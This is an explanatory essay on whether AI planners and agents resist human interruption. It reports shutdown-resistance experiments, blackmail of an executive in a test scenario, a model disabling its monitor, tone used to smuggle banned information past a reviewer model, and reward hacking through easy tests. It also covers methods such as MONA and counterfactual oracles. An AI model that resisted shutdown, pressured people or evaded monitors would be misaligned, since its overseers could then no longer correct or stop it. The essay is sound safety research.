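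When the planner returns for instructions each month, people also get more chances to stop its plan. The manager can say that the office now prefers tea, and the planner can plan for tea from then on. If the planner scores each request separately, on the current month's coffee alone, it gains nothing by influencing the next request. But if it scores coffee over the whole year, a change to tea in June would interrupt its plan, so it has a reason in January to guard against that change.

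The same problem can affect a system that only answers questions. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern suggests that such a system's answers might manipulate users into asking easy, useless questions, or that it might be able to make the world easier to predict by changing it. Both faults require a score that can rise because of what people do after reading an answer, such as the share of questions the system gets right over a year.

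### Scoring answers that nobody reads

Armstrong ended his critique of tools by saying that he preferred an oracle, a system that only answers questions. He later proposed a design, called a counterfactual oracle, meant to stop an oracle from gaining anything through its readers. A random device occasionally hides the answer so that nobody reads it, and the oracle receives a score for accuracy only on those occasions. When people do read the answer, the oracle's score is fixed in advance, whatever they do next.

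Suppose the office manager asks how many cups of coffee her colleagues will drink next month. With ordinary scoring, "none" could be a perfect answer, because she would then order no beans and her colleagues would drink no coffee. A counterfactual oracle can't raise its score this way, because it is scored only when the device hides its answer and the manager, having seen no forecast, orders as usual. Its best answer is therefore an accurate estimate for such a month, perhaps 1,200 cups. Even if the device hides only one answer in 100, the oracle gives this estimate every month because it can't predict which answers the device will hide.

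Scoring the oracle only on answers that nobody reads removes any reason to win approval, hide a fee or bring people back for another question, because an unread answer can't do any of those things. This holds as long as the oracle can't affect the device or the measurement of its accuracy. But nobody can carry out a plan they haven't read, so an oracle scored on whether its own plan kept the office in coffee would get no credit for a good plan.

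The manager could instead ask for a prediction, such as what plan she would write by Friday without help. When the device hides the answer, she writes her plan and a program compares the two. The oracle then has a reason to include a cancellation fee only if she would probably have included one. She gets her plan several days early, but it is no better than one she could have written and has the same faults.

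She could also write Plan A and Plan B herself and ask the oracle how likely each is to succeed. When the device hides the forecast, she picks a plan by tossing a coin, carries it out and uses the result to score the forecast for that plan. An accurate oracle will give 0.81 for Plan A and 0.881 for Plan B. If she also asks how likely she is to abandon each plan, it will give 0.10 and 0.01, and she can see that Plan B's lead comes from making it harder for her to change her mind. She can then decide whether that lead is worth having. The drawback is that she has to come up with the plans, which is the work she wanted the planner to do.

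## Can people find and remove such steps by reading the plan?

A person who reads a plan before it is carried out can catch a guarding step that she might miss in a robot's behaviour. The coffee robot's owner may not learn that it has disabled its off switch until she tries to use it. An office manager with a written plan can see each step in advance and strike one out, ask what it is for or request a different plan. Arbital's *Safe plan identification and verification* includes this kind of questioning in the problem designers have to solve. The AI must find a plan without bad side effects, and the user must be able to confirm, by asking further questions, that it is acceptable.

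People seem to reject plans more often than single actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming assistant reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Users may reject a plan because it is clumsy or because they have changed their minds, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they spot harmful steps.

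### How visible is a guarding step?

Suppose the manager asks for a plan to replace the office's old coffee machine with a plumbed-in one. An openly hostile step would be to cut off the finance director's access to the ordering system until the new machine arrives. Almost anyone who read the plan carefully would object, because the step's only effect is to keep the director from cancelling the order.

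Other guarding steps look like normal office practice. The plan might include telling the staff about the machine only after a plumber has installed it, paying the full price in advance, or leaving the decision to the manager and one colleague. Secrecy, early commitment and consulting fewer people make it harder for anyone to object in time. But they also have innocent purposes, since paying early may earn a discount and two people decide faster than twelve. The manager can see these steps in the plan, but to recognise them as guarding steps, she has to think about how they affect people who might want to stop the purchase.

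Guarding can also come from the way steps combine, which is harder still to see. Here are four steps from a longer plan:

1. Order the machine on Monday. The supplier accepts cancellations until noon on Thursday.
2. Give the old machine to a charity on Thursday morning.
3. Email the staff about the change on Thursday afternoon.
4. Have the plumber install the new machine on Saturday.

Each step is reasonable, but together they mean that the staff hear about the change only after the order is final and the old machine is gone. Moving the email to Tuesday would fix this, but a manager who checks the steps one at a time has no reason to move it.

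### Protections worth keeping

The manager can't just strike out every step that protects the plan, because sensible human plans include many such steps. She would keep a kettle as a backup. She would also get the landlord's permit before anyone drills into a wall, so that the landlord is less likely to halt the job, and hang a "do not disturb" sign on the kitchen door while the plumber works, so that people are less likely to walk in.

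These steps are benign because anyone with a good reason to stop the work still can. The landlord can refuse the permit before the drilling starts. The kettle protects against a late delivery and takes nothing away from anyone. A colleague who smells gas can ignore the sign and open the door, whereas a lock would keep out both her and the people who only want milk.

The same kind of step can be benign or objectionable depending on the details. A 5% deposit lets the manager change her mind at a small cost, but a full nonrefundable payment may leave her no realistic choice. A backup of the supplier list protects against a broken disk, but a backup copy of the planner, running where the IT department can't find it, keeps the department from shutting the planner down. So for each protection, the manager needs to ask whose objection it would block and whether that person could still stop the work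 in time.

### How much do readers catch?

Readers often trust a flawed plan if it looks plausible. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) showed 248 people plans that a language model had written for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or making a credit card payment. Three plans were flawed and three were good. People's trust matched the quality of the flawed plans in only 3% to 27% of cases, depending on the task and the group, compared with 75% to 97% for the good plans.

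About half of the participants could edit the plans, and they deleted steps 394 times. On a five-point quality scale, their edits raised the worst plan from 2.0 to about 2.3 but lowered the good plans from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. The worst plan had combined two actions in one step, which led the assistant to miss a transaction. Nobody who had to accept that plan as written got the right result, and only about one in ten of those who could edit it did. Being able to delete steps therefore helps little if the reader doesn't know which step is wrong. Explanations from the planner may help, since *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) found that they helped people judge its plans more accurately.

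Harm that comes from a combination of steps is harder to catch. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that is allowed to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. The assistant copies the raw invoice rows into a file and, some steps later, asks to send the file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so the request looks harmless on its own. In the study, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, with one of four displays.

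| What people saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Details, original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with their combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

People who saw the full log had every fact they needed but still approved about a third of the harmful requests. Spelling out the combined effect seemed to help further, but with only 20 people per display, this improvement could be due to chance. Spelling it out made no difference when the harm depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved seven of 30 harmful requests with either display. For the coffee machine, spelling out the effect would mean starting the plan with a line such as "The staff will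 hear about this after the deadline for cancelling."

AI reviewers have similar trouble with combinations of steps. *PlanGuard* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on plans for robots, including one that turns on a burner and then puts napkins beside the stove. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 each judged about 80% of the plans correctly, and a small model trained for the task judged 87% correctly. The paper also includes a harder set of 100 plans, in which every step of an unsafe plan looked safe by itself. On this set, the small model was right 67% of the time when it read whole plans and 56% when it judged them step by step. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

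People who have already approved many requests may approve even an obviously dangerous one. In an experiment Anthropic reports, 1,053 paid testers worked with its assistant and, partway through, received one request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The result may exaggerate how careless people are, because the testers were not risking their own files and Anthropic published the figures to explain why its product would stop asking users by default. But *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) also found that frequent, uninformative requests drive users to allow everything. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers who tire, and in its model, asking people to approve more actions can make the whole system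 less safe. These findings favour reading one plan over approving a hundred separate actions.

Supervision can also work well. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people were less likely to fall for manipulative designs in 14 of 16 tasks when they supervised an AI agent, often because they stopped it as soon as it did something unexpected. But supervisors need some sign that something is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent. They readily noticed visible failures but often missed silent defects while feeling confident. A step that guards against interruption gives no such sign, because the coffee machine still arrives on time and works.

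The harms in these studies were mostly mistakes, leaks, bugs and physical hazards, so the figures are only a rough guide to how often people would notice a step that prevents interruption.

### How many plans would she have to read?

A careful reader could still fail if almost every plan she receives is bad. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* argues that this would happen with hard tasks. In it, the forum writer Raemon retells, partly as fiction, a 2022 conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth imagines a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. He expects most of the plans that would work to involve acquiring resources and power. He also expects most ways of doing so to be unfriendly to human values, because specifying "acquire resources" takes little information, while specifying everything people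 care about takes a great deal. This would be true even if no AI had chosen a plan from the list.

Raemon imagines an optimistic researcher who intends to inspect the plans and reject the unfriendly ones. He answers that she may not be able to tell which plans are unfriendly, and that she would have to read a great many before finding a good one. Wentworth adds that the number of possible plans grows exponentially and most of them don't work at all, whereas people imagine asking for 100 plans and finding half of them reasonable.

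Raemon's two difficulties make each other worse. Suppose a reader approves 86% of acceptable plans and 24% of harmful ones, roughly the rates for the best display in Hossain's study. If half the plans she receives are acceptable, about 22% of those she approves will be harmful, but if only one in 100 is acceptable, that share rises to about 97%.

Richard Ngo replied by putting other tasks in place of curing cancer:

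- winning a chess game against a grandmaster
- writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's
- solving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics
- founding a billion-dollar company
- curing cancer
- founding a ten-trillion-dollar company
- taking over the USA
- solving the alignment problem
- taking over the galaxy

Ngo thought the argument clearly fails for chess, very likely fails for the poem and probably fails for the Riemann hypothesis, but he was willing to concede that it works for taking over the galaxy. The wording is the same for every task, so whether the argument holds must depend on the task itself. Raemon's dialogue doesn't identify which feature of curing cancer would decide this.

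One commenter proposed that a task is safe if it is easy or isolated from the real world. Ngo asked why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty and not at half or ten times it. Another commenter pointed out that designers can easily check that a chess program makes only chess moves, whereas a powerful planner that knew about the outside world might drug the grandmaster. Ngo agreed that an arbitrarily powerful planner would be dangerous, but he was asking what some system that people can build could do safely.

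Replacing a coffee machine is easy, even though it isn't isolated from the real world. Offices do it all the time with money and staff they already have, so many plain plans would work. If nine in ten of the plans the manager receives are plain and the approval rates are the same as before, only about 3% of the plans she approves will be harmful. She also knows what a normal plan for buying a machine looks like. She can usually delete a guarding step without ruining the plan, whereas a plan to cure cancer might fail without the step its reader dislikes.

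Although many plain plans exist, the planner may not offer one. If guarding raises the score even slightly, a planner that maximises the chance of success will put a guarded plan first. If the manager rejects it and asks for another, the next one may be the same plan with a slightly different guarding step. She will do better to ask for the first plan with the email on Tuesday.

### Plans that win approval

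Asking for new plans also makes the manager more likely to approve a harmful one. If she misses a quarter of harmful plans and the planner submits five different harmful plans, she has about a 76% chance of approving at least one, assuming her mistakes are independent. This can happen even if the planner doesn't intend to deceive her, because she rejects the plans whose faults she can see, and the harmful plans that remain are the ones that look good to her.

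Training on people's approval applies the same selection on a much larger scale. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. The training raised approval of the model's answers to questions by 6.0% or 9.4%, depending on the reward used, and approval of its programs by 14.3%, but it barely made either more correct. People's error rate in judging the outputs also rose, from 31.3% to 45.7% for programs. For answers, it rose from 42.9% to 58.5% with one reward and from 40.8% to 48.2% with the other. These outputs were not plans, but training a planner on managers' approval would create the same pressure and can reward hiding a guarding step such as the cancellation fee.

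### Approving one step at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method, developed at Google DeepMind, called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The method still relies on approval but limits what a planner can gain from a series of steps.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step gets credit for the rewards that come after it. If late emails to staff led to more coffee machines, training would reinforce late emails even if nobody understood why they helped. MONA credits a step only with its immediate reward and an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing the results, so a step gets no extra credit for helping in a way that the overseer didn't foresee.

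The method targets what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, an undesired strategy that earns a high reward through two or more steps, all of them necessary. The Thursday timetable for the coffee machine has this structure, because the late email prevents objections only when combined with the earlier deadline.

One of their experiments includes a guarding step. An agent in a simple grid world earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 points per move. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent has two boxes and can earn a second point if it first blocks the camera with one of them. Agents that optimised over enough future moves learned to do this. With MONA, the agent optimised one move at a time, using approvals calculated from a well-behaved strategy, and delivered one box without blocking the camera. When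 the researchers added large random errors to the approvals, the agent had to optimise over more moves to do the task well, but it could still do so without blocking the camera.

The other two experiments trained the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but too easy, so it received high rewards for bad code. With MONA, the model received lower rewards during training but wrote code that did better on separate, high-quality tests.

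In the other, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A second model read each summary and penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the first model learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The second model almost never objected. With MONA, nationality did not affect the decisions, and the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality.

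This protection depends on keeping actual results out of the approvals. When Farquhar and his co-authors based approval on the decisions a fixed copy of the model made from each summary, the trained model went back to conveying nationality.

MONA doesn't prevent a single bad step that looks good to the overseer. Paying for the coffee machine in advance could still win approval, and the planner would gain by making the overseer think well of it. The method also loses good strategies that people can't understand, such as a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for current systems because they consider the risks there limited and other safeguards sufficient.

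For a plan-only planner, the protection also depends on what counts as a step. If the planner writes a whole plan at once and receives one reward for it, the plan is a single step, and MONA does not protect against combinations within it. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step as large as people can accurately evaluate. For a coffee machine, that could be the entire plan, as long as somebody compares the dates.

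## Do today's AI systems resist interruption to finish a task?

Some of today's AI systems do resist interruption, at least in tests. When a shutdown would leave a task unfinished, a few language models have interfered with the shutdown in about nine runs out of ten, while others have almost never done so. Changing the wording of the instructions can move the same model from one extreme to the other. Most of this evidence comes from AI agents, which are language models connected to software that runs their commands. Like the coffee robot, such an agent both makes plans and carries them out.

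### A maths test with a shutdown in the middle

The largest of these experiments comes from Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Each model had to solve a list of simple maths problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, the model saw a notice that its next request would start a shutdown. It could make the request and let the shutdown happen, or interfere with the shutdown mechanism and carry on with the remaining problems.

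Thorstad gives the rates of resistance for the three most capable models in the experiment, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4. Without an instruction to allow shutdown, they resisted in 88% to 95% of trials. With such an instruction in the user's message, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials when told to accept shutdown even at the expense of its current task, and in 2% when told that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

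The position of the instruction mattered too. Developers can put standing instructions in a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's message. Schlatter and his co-authors were surprised that models obeyed the instruction to allow shutdown less often when it was in the system prompt. Some models interfered in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. Position may also explain why Chin reports a rate of about 90% for Grok 4 under a strengthened instruction.

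This experiment gave the models about as strong a reason to guard against interruption as a task can. A model could finish all the problems if it interfered successfully, but had no chance of finishing them if it did nothing. For the coffee robot, disabling the switch raised the chance of success by less than two percentage points. The models also had notice of the interruption, so they didn't have to predict it. High rates of interference in the maths test therefore don't imply that a model would take precautions on an errand that people rarely interrupt.

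### Would clearer instructions be enough?

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* used a similar test to find out why models resist. A model had to collect maths problems and submit all its answers at the end. The third time it asked for a problem, it was told that its next request would shut it down. The researchers varied the instructions, ran each version 1,000 times, and counted how often Gemini 2.5 Pro immediately made the request that would shut it down.

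| Version of the test | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to comply with a shutdown notice | 84% |
| Shutdown explicitly outranks every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, but the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, shutdown after the task is finished | 100% |

The team counted anything except an immediate request as non-compliance, including attempts to save work or submit the answers early, so the first figure doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. The two sets of rates are not comparable because Schlatter and colleagues counted only successful resistance.

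The clearest instructions also worked on o3 and a smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini, in 500 runs each. BlueDot Impact's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited* describes a small independent replication. In it, o4-mini first resisted shutdown in Palisade's test, then complied in all 100 runs when the instructions used wording modelled on Google DeepMind's.

The successful wording ranked shutdown above the maths problems and also told the model to keep requesting problems, because Gemini had sometimes treated accepting shutdown as meaning it should stop responding. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from explaining how to comply. Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well in the team's own test. The team doesn't claim that its wording would work everywhere, and even 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

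### Finishing the task, misreading the instructions or wanting to survive

The resistance in these tests has three main possible explanations. The model might interfere because a shutdown would prevent it from finishing the task, which is the instrumental reason Russell and Omohundro described. It might be confused about whether the task or the shutdown has priority. Or it might have learned in training to avoid shutdown as an end in itself.

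All three predict resistance in the original maths test, so researchers have to change the test to separate them.

| Change to the test | If the reason is the task | If the reason is confusion | If the reason is survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task is already finished | No resistance | No resistance | Resistance continues |
| Shutdown clearly has priority | Resistance may continue | No resistance | Resistance may continue |
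| Another system will finish the task | Less resistance | Little change | Little change |
| The task is finished and the shutdown is permanent | No resistance | No resistance | Resistance increases |

Google DeepMind made the first change in a control experiment, and all three models complied every time. This result is good evidence against a strong survival motive in those models. It doesn't distinguish between the other two explanations, because finishing the task also removes the conflict between the instructions.

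Gemini's written reasoning supports the explanation that it was confused. In a third of the runs where it resisted shutdown without having been told in advance to comply, it raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the challenge. When it had been told to comply, it resisted in fewer runs but raised this possibility in 89% of them. One commenter on the study still found the resistance strange, since a student who has agreed to give up his pen during a maths quiz wouldn't hide it. A member of the team replied that the situation was more like an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early. A player may assume that the real puzzle is how to take the key and keep playing.

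Another commenter argued that the results with clear instructions hadn't refuted the instrumental explanation. A model can recognise that avoiding shutdown would help with its task but give more weight to an explicit order, much as the office robot wants to fetch coffee but also cares about leaving its owner in control. A clear enough order would then end the resistance without removing the instrumental reason for it.

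A member of the team replied by separating a narrow claim from a general one. The narrow claim is that a model avoids shutdown because it would stop the task the model has just received. The general claim is that training has made the model seek to preserve itself whatever it is doing. He thought that instruction-following and the narrow claim together explained all the results, so he no longer counted the maths test as evidence for the general claim. The coffee argument depends only on the narrow claim, which he found much less worrying because people choose the task and can add a limit to it. His critic replied that if a model rediscovers the value of avoiding shutdown with every new task, the result is much the same as if it had a lasting motive.

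According to NDTV Profit's *Why Are Top AI Models Resisting Shutdown Command?* (2025), Palisade thought it most likely that reinforcement learning had taught some models to put completing tasks above following instructions carefully. Chin adds that training on maths and coding mostly rewards the correct final answer, so it may also reward getting around obstacles. A model trained like this could resist shutdown out of habit, without comparing plans. Telling the model that another system would finish the maths problems could help distinguish habit from planning, because a model that compared plans would then have less reason to interfere, while one acting out of habit might still resist.

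### "You will never run again"

The models Palisade tested were far more likely to resist when the researchers told them, "You will never run again." This seems to favour a survival motive, but a model that cared only about the maths problems would also have more reason to resist a permanent shutdown, because nobody could restart it later to finish them. In terms of the earlier inequality, the message lowers r, the chance that the task still gets done after an interruption.

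Palisade also reported that models continued to resist when it made the instructions clear and told them that only their computer environment would shut down. It concluded that survival behaviour and ambiguity "can't be the whole explanation". Google DeepMind found no resistance when it warned the model that it would be wiped and replaced, but it tested this warning only alongside an instruction so clear that resistance had already disappeared. A better way to test for a survival motive would be to announce a permanent shutdown after the task was finished, without an instruction that shutdown had priority.

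In Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite?*, the psychologist Peter J. Marshall warns against inferring a survival drive from behaviour that looks like an animal's. A rabbit that runs from a fox and a model that interferes with a shutdown both keep themselves going, but the rabbit must constantly rebuild its own body to stay alive. Marshall regards the resistance that remained under clear instructions as an open question.

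In *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, Rogelberg (2026) reported for Fortune that chatbots defied orders and deceived users who asked them to delete another model. None of the three explanations obviously covers this finding, because deleting another model doesn't threaten the chatbot's own survival and would interfere with its task only if the task depended on that model.

### When a person stands in the way

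In the maths test, models interfered with software. Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, by Lynch and colleagues, tested whether models would act against a person. According to Chin, 16 models from several companies each received a normal business goal and access to a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down later that day and was having an affair. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

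Blackmail was a guarding step in this scenario because it made the shutdown less likely, so the model could keep pursuing its goal. But the researchers had deliberately removed less harmful ways of achieving the goal. The result shows that some models will take a harmful step when the alternative is failure, but it is little evidence of how often they would choose a harmful step over a harmless one. Telling the models not to blackmail anyone made blackmail less frequent but did not eliminate it. Anthropic had not seen such behaviour in real use, and Chin reports that more recent Claude models score at or near zero on the same test.

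The scenario threatened both the model's operation and its goal, so we can't tell from it which threat mattered. A commenter on Google DeepMind's study pointed out that Anthropic's paper seems to report resistance even in models without a specific goal. Such resistance would be hard to explain as an attempt to finish a task.

Tests of OpenAI's o1 by Apollo Research, another organisation that evaluates AI systems, give some support to the instrumental explanation. Chin reports that o1 tried to disable the system monitoring it in about 5% of tests when its instructions strongly emphasised its goal, but in less than 1% when they did not. One would expect this difference if the goal was the reason for the behaviour. Apollo designed these tests to find out whether o1 could scheme, not how often it would do so in normal use.

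### How do newer models respond to a request to stop?

The models in the experiments above date from 2025 or earlier. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer ones in *ShutdownMod*. They cut off recordings of agents at work, inserted a request to stop and looked at what the model did next. A third of the recordings came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs in real software, and a third from Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks for an agent working at a computer's command line. The rest came from SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between developers and coding assistants. There were 150 tasks or sessions and six wordings of the request, with ten interruptions for each combination, making 63,000 tests across the seven models.

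A model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it or check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from a trusted operator. Models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Biyani and colleagues also ran the two benchmarks without the signature check, so that the request was just a line of text from an unknown sender. Finally, they hid requests to stop in files and data that the agent read during its work, where the right response was to ignore them. These are the results for Terminal-Bench:

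| Model | Failed to stop, check available | Failed to stop, no check | Stopped for a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

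Anthropic's Fable 5 failed to stop in 23% of tests when it couldn't check the request to stop, but in almost none when it could. It also ignored all but one of the hidden requests. This looks more like caution about the sender than determination to finish the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely failed to stop, whether or not it could check the request, but a stranger could usually stop it by planting a sentence in a file. Comparing these models takes more than a single rate of "resistance", because a good agent has to obey its operator and ignore impostors.

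Doubts about the sender don't explain every failure. On SWE-chat, about 61% of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and learned that the request was genuine. Some failures were probably mistakes rather than defiance, since in 18.5% of the cases on SWE-chat the model agreed to stop but selected the option to postpone. In others, the model put the task first, which was the reason it gave in 12% of failures on SWE-bench, 22% on Terminal-Bench and about 26% on SWE-chat. When a warning about its budget included an order to stop, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In another test, it confirmed that a shutdown request was genuine and then postponed it because it had not yet submitted its finished work.

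These explanations are weak evidence of what caused the behaviour, because a separate AI model sorted them into categories and about half of the failures on SWE-bench came with no explanation. The pattern of failures gives a little more evidence. Models were least likely to carry on when the request said that the team had cancelled the task, as we would expect if they were trying to finish something worthwhile. A survival motive would also predict this, because that request didn't mention shutting down the model. But on SWE-chat, models were most likely to carry on after "Stop now, please. Do not continue with the task", which doesn't mention shutting down the model either. This counts somewhat against the survival explanation.

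On SWE-bench, the failure rate rose from 0.3% early in the recording to 1.2% at the end, and models more often wrote that they had nearly finished. Similarly, a robot ten steps from its owner's desk might deliver the coffee before switching itself off. On Terminal-Bench, however, the failure rate peaked in the middle and then fell, and on SWE-chat it hardly changed.

Continuing to work after a request to stop is also less serious than interfering with a shutdown mechanism. Biyani and colleagues note that their method measures only how an agent responds to a request it has already received. An agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would therefore get a perfect score.

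### Other tests of models and robots

Some newer models still interfere with the shutdown mechanism. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* describes an October 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 by Fangcun AI, a safety organisation in Beijing. The model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests when it was only warned of the shutdown, but in about 2% when it was explicitly told to allow it. Rzeczpospolita's *Sztuczna inteligencja sabotowała mechanizm wyłączania. Niepokojące wyniki badań* explains that the test, much like Palisade's, gave the model a series of maths problems with a shutdown warning partway through.

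In a longer task, the same model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere with that program. This is a different way of getting past an obstacle, and it involved no threat to the model itself. Fangcun's researchers wrote that the model's "drive to finish the job can still override caution". They also found it safer than earlier DeepSeek V4 models in several respects, but cautioned that it often seemed to recognise that it was being tested.

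A larger DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, resisted being switched off in some of the tests run by Concordia AI, another Beijing organisation. DeepSeek paid for the tests, and Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación* reports that the company promised not to change or block the results.

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports a similar experiment on a machine that resembles Russell's robot, a robot dog controlled by a language model and given the task of patrolling a room. When the model saw a person press a large red button marked "DOG SHUTDOWN", it acted to prevent the shutdown in three of ten trials with the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made this less common in simulation but didn't eliminate it. The physical trials show that the behaviour can occur outside a purely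 software task, but ten are too few to estimate a rate, since three in ten is compatible with anything from about 7% to 65%.

### Do the tests predict ordinary use?

Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer too much from the maths test. It involved no significant harm, it was one study of one task, most of the resistance that survived clear instructions came from Grok 4, and Google DeepMind's better instructions eliminated resistance in the models it tried. The first reason matters for catastrophes, which are his subject, but less for ordinary tasks such as a list of maths problems. The later tests weaken the second and third reasons, since they found some resistance on other tasks and in other models. The fourth still holds for users who know in advance that they should mention shutdown, but someone sending a robot for coffee probably wouldn't think to do so.

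In a broader review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence supports it but has serious limitations. The rating isn't an estimate of how likely the behaviour is. None of the 19 studies gave strong grounds for expecting its results to carry over to real use. The reviewers also chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results.

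Models may behave differently if they recognise a test, but it is uncertain whether this makes them resist interruption more or less. In the maths test, treating the shutdown as a puzzle may have encouraged resistance. In Anthropic's blackmail scenario, Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when it treated the situation as real in its reasoning. The SWE-chat recordings reduce this problem. AI judges scored how likely transcripts were to be tests, and the SWE-chat transcripts averaged 0.79, close to the 0.81 for transcripts from real use. In the SWE-chat tests, four of the seven models always stopped, while Qwen failed to stop 6.1% of the time.

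*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of how people can interrupt AI agents, points out that nobody has reliable figures for how often agents resist interruption in real use. Rzeczpospolita mentions cases in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments, but an escape is evidence of resistance to interruption only if the agent was also acting against an attempt to stop or correct it.

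### Models that recommend but don't act

*The Law of Stop* also notes that a model's output becomes an action only when a program runs it. So for a system that only produces plans, the relevant evidence is what it recommends.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) has a model compare performance figures for two systems and recommend keeping the current one or replacing it. In one version, the model plays the current system, which faces termination, and in the other it plays the proposed replacement. The figures are the same in both versions, so the model's role shouldn't affect its answer. The test counts how often the model recommends keeping the current system when playing it, but replacing it when playing the proposed replacement.

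This bias was strongest when the two systems differed in performance by less than 2%. With a gap that small, either system would do the work about equally well, so finishing the task gives the model little reason to favour itself. The result could reflect a survival motive, but the model could also be playing its assigned role, as an actor cast as a job applicant would argue for getting the job.

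*Survive at All Costs* (2026) has models choose between two written strategies while under threat. Models are prompted to give "superficial thoughts" to show to users and "true inner thoughts" that nobody else will know. This wording encourages the model to invent a hidden motive, so a selfish answer might reveal more about the prompt than about the model.

Both tests put the model's own survival at stake. In the office's coffee plan, the planner's survival may not matter at all, and resistance to interruption would take the form of a cancellation fee or a late email to the staff. A more direct test would be to ask a model for the same plan several times, varying only how likely the finance director was to cancel the order. If the model added more steps to prevent cancellation as that chance rose, it would be protecting the plan from interruption, even with nothing to gain for itself.

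## Can a planner be built that leaves people free to stop it?

Designers can remove a planner's reason to prevent its own shutdown, but the methods they have proposed so far tend to create a new problem with the off switch or make the planner worse at its job. The simplest method is to penalize tampering with the switch. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argue against this because a planner that still gains from avoiding shutdown will search for kinds of tampering that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare it to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. They would rather find a design in which the planner gains nothing by avoiding shutdown, so that it never searches for ways to do so.

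### Rewarding the robot for stopping

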